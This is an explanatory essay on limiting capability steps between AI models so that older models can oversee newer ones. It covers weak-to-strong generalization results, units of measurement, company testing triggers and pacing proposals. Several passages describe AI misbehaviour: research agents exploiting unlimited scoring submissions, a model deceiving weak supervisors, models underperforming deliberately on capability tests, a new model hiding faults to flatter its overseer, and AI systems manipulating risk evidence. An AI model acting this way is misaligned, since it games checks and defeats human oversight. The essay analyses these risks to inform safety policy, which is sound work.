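In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a weak model could teach a stronger one to do a task better than the weak model can, a setup meant to resemble people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They used models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The models shared a general design and training data, so compute was a reasonable measure of the gap between them.

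The researchers first trained a small model on a task with correct answers. That model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They reported the result as *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score).

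A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Small gain |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to over 40% | PGR falls | Clear gain |
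| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | No clear fall | No gain |

On chess puzzles, widening the compute gap made the weak teacher less useful. Using two intermediate models helped, just as smaller steps help in the Elo calculation when the Guard has an advantage. On the language benchmarks, however, a wider gap raised PGR. A cap on log-compute would therefore have improved supervision on the chess puzzles but done little or nothing for it on the language benchmarks.

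The training method also made a large difference. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap between teacher and student was small, it sometimes made results slightly worse.

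*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) tested whether a strong model trained by a weak one behaves worse where the weak model can't detect it. Adding an intermediate model between the two improved overall performance and consistently lowered the study's measure of deception. This supports using smaller steps, although the strong model was always the same 7-billion-parameter model.

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic. Future models may be much better at predicting what people would say, and so may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a weak model's. The students had also probably seen human discussions of similar tasks during pretraining, which no model could do for tasks beyond human ability. Unlike a Houdini, the students had no instruction to defeat their supervisor.

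### The share recovered depends on the unit

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a ratio of two differences, so a linear change of scale doesn't affect it, but a nonlinear change alters it and can reverse which of two results looks better.

| Weak model, student, ceiling | PGR in accuracy | PGR in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 80%, 90% | 50% | 40% |
| 52%, 60%, 70% | 44% | 42% |

In these invented examples, supervision works better in the first row than in the second when measured in accuracy, but worse when measured in log-odds. Later researchers have used different units. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR with *excess risk*, which measures how much worse a model's expected loss is than the best possible. If loss counts wrong answers, this gives the same PGR as accuracy, but other losses can give a different one.

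Whether weak supervision helps at all can depend on the measure. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained language models partly to imitate the predictions of smaller ones. This improved benchmark accuracy and the prediction of unfamiliar kinds of text. But the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, got worse at predicting text like its training data, whichever smaller teacher it had.

The result also depends on much besides the size of the gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that in a simple statistical model, a student can outperform its teacher even when both have the same capacity and training rule. It also finds that an intermediate number of weak labels works best, and cites experiments on language models in which adding more labels eventually removed the benefit. Similarly, Burns and colleagues had found that when the gap was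 large, students often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a theoretical analysis, that the student should not train on weak labels for too long. The weak model also needs to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

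The same capability gap can produce very different results. The clearest evidence comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which used the same weak model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the same strong model, with 4 billion, throughout. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

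The improvement did not always transfer. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another of their methods failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and sometimes exploited this, so part of the 0.97 may reflect fitting to that test. A step limit based on PGR would have to specify the training method and the task as well as the gap.

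### Restating the results in Elo

Engels and colleagues suggest treating training on weak labels as another oversight game with its own Elo ratings, but leave this for future work. Part of the conversion is simple, because if each test question counts as a game, one unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points. The PGR in the log-odds column above is therefore also the PGR in Elo.

Chess puzzles are the best candidates for a fuller conversion, because the website that supplied them rates each one by treating people's attempts as games against the puzzle. A researcher could use the puzzles each model solves to estimate ratings for the weak model, the student and the ceiling on the same scale. These estimates would be imperfect, because the puzzle ratings reflect how hard people find a whole puzzle, while Burns and colleagues tested only its first move. Puzzles that are easy for people can also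 be hard for models.

The model that predicts people's preferences between chatbot answers gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores is the model's estimate of the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Multiplying the scores by 174 would convert them to Elo points, but these would rate the *answers*. To rate the model itself, a researcher would have to use how often its predictions are right.

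Some later studies report win rates, which are easier to convert to Elo. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses a 3-billion-parameter model to train one with 7 billion, and tests both on two sets of chat prompts. Standard preference training raised the smaller model's win rate from 13.8% to 29.4% on the first set, after adjusting for length, and from 30.5% to 42.4% on the second, after adjusting for style. Against a fixed opponent, those gains equal about 166 and 90 Elo points, so the same training produces a step nearly twice as large on the first set as on the second.

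Converting the scores would still not give a success rate for oversight, because a Guard either wins or loses, while a student can recover any share of the gap. Someone would have to decide what share counts as success, and the first row of the invented examples would pass a 50% threshold in accuracy but fail the same threshold in log-odds. The gap between teacher and student would also have to be converted from compute to general Elo, but Burns and colleagues state their models' compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and most of those models never had an Arena rating.

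## Rules that limit or react to a step

Leading AI companies have written step sizes into their safety policies, measured in effective compute rather than success at oversight. These rules mostly required new safety tests once a model had moved far enough beyond the last one tested, rather than capping the capability step.

### Triggers in company policies

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In October 2024, Anthropic extended its three-month interval to six months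 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testing so often left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

In base-10 log units, OpenAI's trigger is 0.30, Anthropic's is 0.60 and Google DeepMind's is 0.78. A developer that increased effective compute a hundredfold, or 2 log units, would reach OpenAI's trigger six times, Anthropic's three times and Google DeepMind's twice.

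Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the last numerical version of the company's rule for when a model needs full testing. The rule applied to any model "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used a time limit for those improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. If neither condition applied, the model needed no further testing unless the employee in charge of the policy asked for it.

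Two other provisions came closer to a cap. If a model fell just short of a dangerous level, the same employee could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, Anthropic would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute.

The calendar rule matters for a step like the one from GPT-4o to o1, which came almost entirely from training after pretraining. A six-month clock starting at GPT-4o's release in May 2024 would have run out in November, two months after o1-preview was released and a month before o1 was. A three-month clock would have run out before either release.

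All three companies have since dropped their numbers. In its February 2025 update, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models regularly but stated no interval in compute. OpenAI's April 2025 update covered every frontier model it planned to release, plus smaller updates that turned out to be unexpectedly capable. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, it publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes a general risk report every three to six months.

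### How test scores become effective compute

Developers have to infer effective compute from performance because they can't measure it directly. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that a developer would get by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. To estimate K, a developer trains several models with the old method, plots their scores against compute and fits a curve. The developer then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score.

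The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the curve. In the illustrative family from the section on loss and accuracy, a fourfold increase in compute produces very different gains at different starting levels of compute.

| Starting compute | Score | Score after a fourfold increase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.04 |
| 10²² | 30.7% | 45.2% | 14.5 |
| 10²³ | 59.4% | 78.3% | 18.9 |
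| 10²⁴ | 86.2% | 92.8% | 6.6 |
| 10²⁶ | 97.8% | 98.5% | 0.7 |

A rule triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute therefore applies after a 19-point gain on this benchmark in the middle of the range, but after a 0.7-point gain near the ceiling. Log effective compute is a benchmark score rescaled using the model family's own scaling curve.

The rescaling also magnifies noise where the curve is flat. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions. A score one standard error too low or too high would put the 10²³ model at 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²³ operations. For the 10²⁶ model, being off by one standard error would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ or 2.4 × 10²⁶, which differ by more than the fourfold trigger.

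Whether a step reaches a fourfold trigger also depends on the choice of tests. The step from GPT-4o to o1 would fall below the trigger if judged by SimpleQA and far above it if judged by AIME. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, so the apparent size of such a step would have depended on the weights. The company called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

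### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's current policy has one numerical threshold for the rate of progress, meant to detect when AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic will consider it met if overall AI capabilities are progressing twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as any earlier sustained rate. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling and that the pace will keep rising.

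According to a footnote, doubled progress means two normal years of growth in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. A year of doubled progress would then bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. In base-10 log units, growth rises from 0.95 to 1.91.

If training compute still grew only threefold in the faster year of that example, better methods would have to supply the other factor of 27. A rule based on raw compute would miss that factor, because it would count the same threefold step in both years.

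Defining doubled progress as two years' progress in one year avoids part of the problem with units. To check whether a developer has reached the level its old trend would have reached a year later, one only has to compare which level is higher. But someone has to extrapolate the old trend, and the result depends on the unit, as it did for Anthropic's slope ratio. Suppose a developer's time horizon rose from 1 hour to 4 hours in a normal year. Adding 3 hours a year gives 10 hours after two more years, while doubling twice a year gives 64 hours.

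In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the index rises linearly with log effective compute, and effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, then a 1.9-fold speedup corresponds to about 65-fold growth in a year, with the interval running from 27-fold to 470-fold.

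METR's overall range for the speed-up, which also reflects other evidence, was 1.3 to 3 times, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Both ranges include the threshold of 2, so we cannot tell from the data whether Anthropic is above or below it.

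People nevertheless disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached it. After METR's investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it seemed to have been crossed already, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The same post points out that the answer depends on which models one counts. With public models alone, one could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

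Crossing the line would require outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Anthropic would delay development of the next model only in certain cases, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind and it could not yet make a strong argument that it had contained the risks.

### Proposals to pace development

Several proposals from 2026 would slow AI development without naming a maximum step. The most detailed set comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the US government, each with its own unit.

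| Option | Example of the limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving outside customers | Share of compute |
| Minimum allocations | 70% of compute for customers, 25% for published safety research | Share of compute |
| Older models only in AI research | Models must have finished training at least 9 months earlier | Months, or a maximum ECI |
| Cap on risk | Under 1% existential risk per company per month | Probability per month |

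The minimum allocations would leave 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable. If the company tripled its total compute, it could also triple the compute it used for this purpose. The AI Futures Project therefore wants regulators to measure capabilities, perhaps with ECI and some private tests, and adjust the shares. The rule would then depend again on ECI's link function. The group also concedes that a constant share would add most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels, although extra time would be more valuable later.

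The rule about older models tightens when progress speeds up. If ECI rises by 14 points a year, a 9-month-old model is about 10.5 points behind the newest one, and if that rate doubles, the gap grows to about 21 points. A larger gap helps stop a new model from influencing its successor before people understand it, but it works against the purpose of a step limit if the older model also has to check the new one. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the rule, but it worries that companies could abuse the exemptions.

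The cap on risk directly limits what the group wants to reduce, and it would let a company take a large step if it had a strong safety case. In the group's example, three leading companies create a total AI takeover risk of about 40%. This is consistent with each company running a 1% risk every month for 18 months, which gives 42%, but a longer period at the same monthly limit would add more risk. The larger difficulty is that outside assessors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, under pressure from the companies they assess.

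Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", along with embedded outside evaluators and international coordination. He describes pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have.

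Two months later, a more specific follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), listed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), another principle would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

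The waiting period limits time, but it needs a unit of capability to decide which models must wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) generously assumed that the waiting period would apply to every small improvement, and estimated a median delay of about 2 months for full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly any white-collar job. A developer that divided its progress into small updates, and argued that none was significantly more capable than the last, might never have to wait.

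Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but in the model behind Lifland's estimates this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because other research continued.

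Pacing in one country also depends on the size of its lead. Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and reported in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at roughly 4 to 8 months. Measuring a lead in months requires only a ranking of models, since the lead is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best, but it doesn't measure how much more capable the leader is now.

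Some proposals set a fixed level but don't limit the size of a step. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends specifying when automated AI research becomes dangerous enough to act on, and then giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. Curvature doesn't affect which models are above a fixed level, because converting the scores and the level to another scale keeps them in the same order as long as the conversion is increasing. But a developer could still go from well below the level to far above it in one step.

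### The case for and against compute

A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, so a compute cap can prevent a step. A cap on test scores takes effect only after the model has been at least partly trained.

Outsiders can also check compute more easily than capability. The chips are physical objects in known buildings, and auditors could inspect records or monitor the network traffic in a data centre. The AI Futures Project also points out that compute rules apply to all companies equally and that violations are fairly clear-cut, which makes favouritism easier to detect. By contrast, a company could train a model to do badly on the tests that a capability rule uses. Catching this would take much more work than counting operations, though the group thinks auditors could probably do it by giving the model extra training on similar tasks and searching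 the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

The case against using compute is that it misses gains from better methods. METR's findings at Anthropic are the strongest recent example, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. A cap on that growth could therefore have allowed the entire speed-up. The reasoning training that produced o1 is an earlier example.

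Effective compute is meant to account for better methods, which raw compute misses, but it gives up most of the advantages of raw compute. Nobody knows a new method's multiplier until they have tested a model trained with it, and the estimate depends on the benchmark. This makes it hard for a regulator to have a number that reflects better methods and is also known in advance.

### Two caps on steps P and Q

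The choice of unit can change which steps a rule allows. In the illustrative family, step P raises compute from 10²² to 10²³ operations and adds 28.8 percentage points of accuracy, while step Q raises compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ and adds 11.6 points. If a regulator capped each step at a tenfold increase in compute, P would be allowed and Q would not, whereas a 20-point cap on accuracy gains would have the opposite result.

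| Rule | Step P | Step Q |
|---|---|---|
| At most a tenfold increase in compute | Allowed | Blocked |
| At most 20 points of accuracy | Blocked | Allowed |
| Both caps must hold | Blocked | Blocked |
| The developer chooses which cap applies | Allowed | Allowed |

Both caps look moderate, but they give opposite answers for each step. Changing the limits wouldn't help much, because any compute cap between tenfold and a hundredfold allows P and blocks Q, while any accuracy cap between 11.6 and 28.8 points blocks P and allows Q.

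The company triggers would also lead to a different testing schedule from a trigger based on scores. Anthropic's fourfold rule would require one round of tests during P and three during Q, while testing after every 5-point gain in accuracy would mean five rounds during P and two during Q.

We can't tell from the example which cap is better, because it includes no data on oversight. If the old model could easily check its successor after Q but not after P, the accuracy cap would be right, at least for these two steps. The remedies below are ways to deal with this uncertainty.

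### Stopping when any unit exceeds its cap

A cautious regulator could apply both caps at once, as in the third row of the table. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a rule of this type, which required full testing after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. The second condition can trigger testing for a step that doesn't meet the first.

The drawback of applying both caps is that the stricter one always limits the step. From 10²² operations, the accuracy cap would limit the next model to about 5.8 times the compute. From 10²⁴, where fewer than 20 points of accuracy remain to be gained, only the compute cap would matter. A developer going from 10²² to 10²⁶ in the largest permitted steps would need four steps under either cap alone but five under both, adding one more handover at which a flaw could go undetected.

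Using more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a regulator used ten independent tests, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a step was too large, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The tests in use now are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but the tenth test would also add less protection than an independent one.

### Converting between units locally

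A developer could also choose one unit and convert it into others only near the current model, where even a curved relationship between units is nearly straight. It would estimate how many points of accuracy a small increase in compute adds, state the error in that estimate, and use the unfavourable end of the range.

Local conversion works tolerably for small steps. In the illustrative family, the slope at 10²² operations predicts a gain of 4.4 points from doubling compute, and the true gain is 5.8. At 10²⁴, the prediction is 4.7 and the true gain is 3.9. For a tenfold increase, however, the prediction is about half the true gain at 10²² (14.5 points against 28.8) and too high by three quarters at 10²⁴ (15.6 against 8.9). Local conversion is therefore least reliable for large steps, which are the ones that most need a limit.

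It also requires smaller models trained in the same way, and the results apply only while the training method stays the same. If the developer adopts a new optimizer or adds reasoning training, it has to measure the slope again. Near a benchmark's ceiling, the error band can become so wide that the developer can't show that any useful step is below the cap.

### Adding a margin

A regulator could also keep one unit and set a stricter limit than it thinks necessary. Similarly, Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with tests designed to give a warning while a model was still at one sixth of the effective compute at which it would be dangerous. A model that barely passed one test would therefore be at most two thirds of that amount by the next test.

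Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. The illustrative family shows one reason why this is difficult. A sixfold increase in compute adds about 21 points of accuracy from 10²² operations but only 8 from 10²⁴, so the same buffer covers a much larger accuracy gain at the lower starting point.

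Margins slow development and can add new risks. Lowering a tenfold cap to fivefold raises the number of steps between 10²² and 10²⁶ from four to six. In the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues analysed, very small steps could make the whole chain less reliable. Margins also can't correct for a unit that barely reflects a change in capability. For example, even a twofold compute cap would have allowed o1.

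### Limiting steps by measured oversight

The most direct remedy is to measure whether the old model can still check the new one, instead of measuring the gap between them. A tester could plant faults in the new model's work, or instruct the new model to hide some, and count how many the old model finds. Development would continue only if the old model kept finding more than, for example, 95% of the faults.

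This turns a limit on a difference into a limit on a level, so stating the result in log-odds or Elo points would not change which models pass. The tester would still have to choose the tasks, and in experiments by Engels and colleagues, the success rate at the same 400-point gap ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games. The rule would also have to specify how much reasoning time the old model gets and what tools it may use.

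Showing that failures are rare also takes many trials. If the old model catches every fault in 30 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. The trials would have to use faults like the ones that matter, which nobody has thought of yet.

The new model might behave differently in the test than elsewhere. To pass, it could deliberately hide its faults badly, making its overseer look better than it is. Anthropic similarly warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

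Finally, an oversight test can't be run until the new model exists, so the developer can't know before training whether the step will be too large. It could reduce this problem by testing copies saved during training and stopping when the success rate falls too low. Compute would be a convenient way to schedule those tests, because the developer can count operations exactly during training. But if the tests are too far apart, the model could still pass the limit between two of them.

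### What counts as one step

A cap on each step does not limit the total unless the rule also defines a step. Suppose a rule requires new checks after a fourfold increase over the previous model. A developer could release five models in a row, each with three times the effective compute of the last, for a total increase of 243-fold without triggering the checks.

Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through full testing, so small increases added up. The current policy compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. An analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a release, counts. If each release came with such an analysis, the point of comparison would move up each time, and a series of small steps might never include a "significantly more capable" model. The general report, due every three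 to six months regardless of the size of any step, is a backstop.

Caps designed to preserve oversight also require the intermediate model to actually do the checking. If a developer pauses at a fourfold increase, runs a short test and resumes training, it has formally added a step, but the original model may still be the only one that anyone has good reason to trust. A meaningful step would end with people and the old model examining the new one closely enough to let it oversee the next. That takes time, so a rule might also need a minimum period between steps.

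Internal models make steps even harder to count. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An outsider who compares only public releases could mistake several small steps for one large one. Mistaking one large step for several small ones is also possible, if the internal models came quickly and nobody used one to check the next. Auditors with access to the company could tell these cases apart.

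Whether tools and thinking time count as part of a model also matters. A developer might add better tools or more thinking time months after release, and a rule that applies only to new training runs would not count this as a step.

### Who chooses the unit

If the developer can choose the unit after seeing the results, a step passes if it meets the cap in any one unit. In the last row of the table above, the developer reports P as a tenfold increase in compute and Q as a gain of 11.6 points, and both pass. Under that rule, the developer could go from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations in three steps, rather than the five needed when both caps must hold. The last step could be any size, because a model that already scores 86.2% cannot gain 20 more points.

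This can happen even when a developer is honest. It may believe that a saturated benchmark no longer means much, that older tests deserve less weight, or that an internal model is only an experiment. Each of these judgments may be reasonable, and each changes the size of the step. The people making them also have a commercial interest in the result.

One solution is to specify the unit, tests, weights and point of comparison before training begins. An outside body could calculate the result, using some questions the developer has never seen. But a fixed set of tests goes out of date quickly, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did in 14 months.

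Rule-makers therefore need a way to change their tests, and whoever controls those changes largely controls the limit. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One safeguard would be to run the old and new tests on the same models whenever a rule changes, and to publish both results. If the latest step looked much smaller on the new tests, outsiders could at least see that the change of unit caused the difference.
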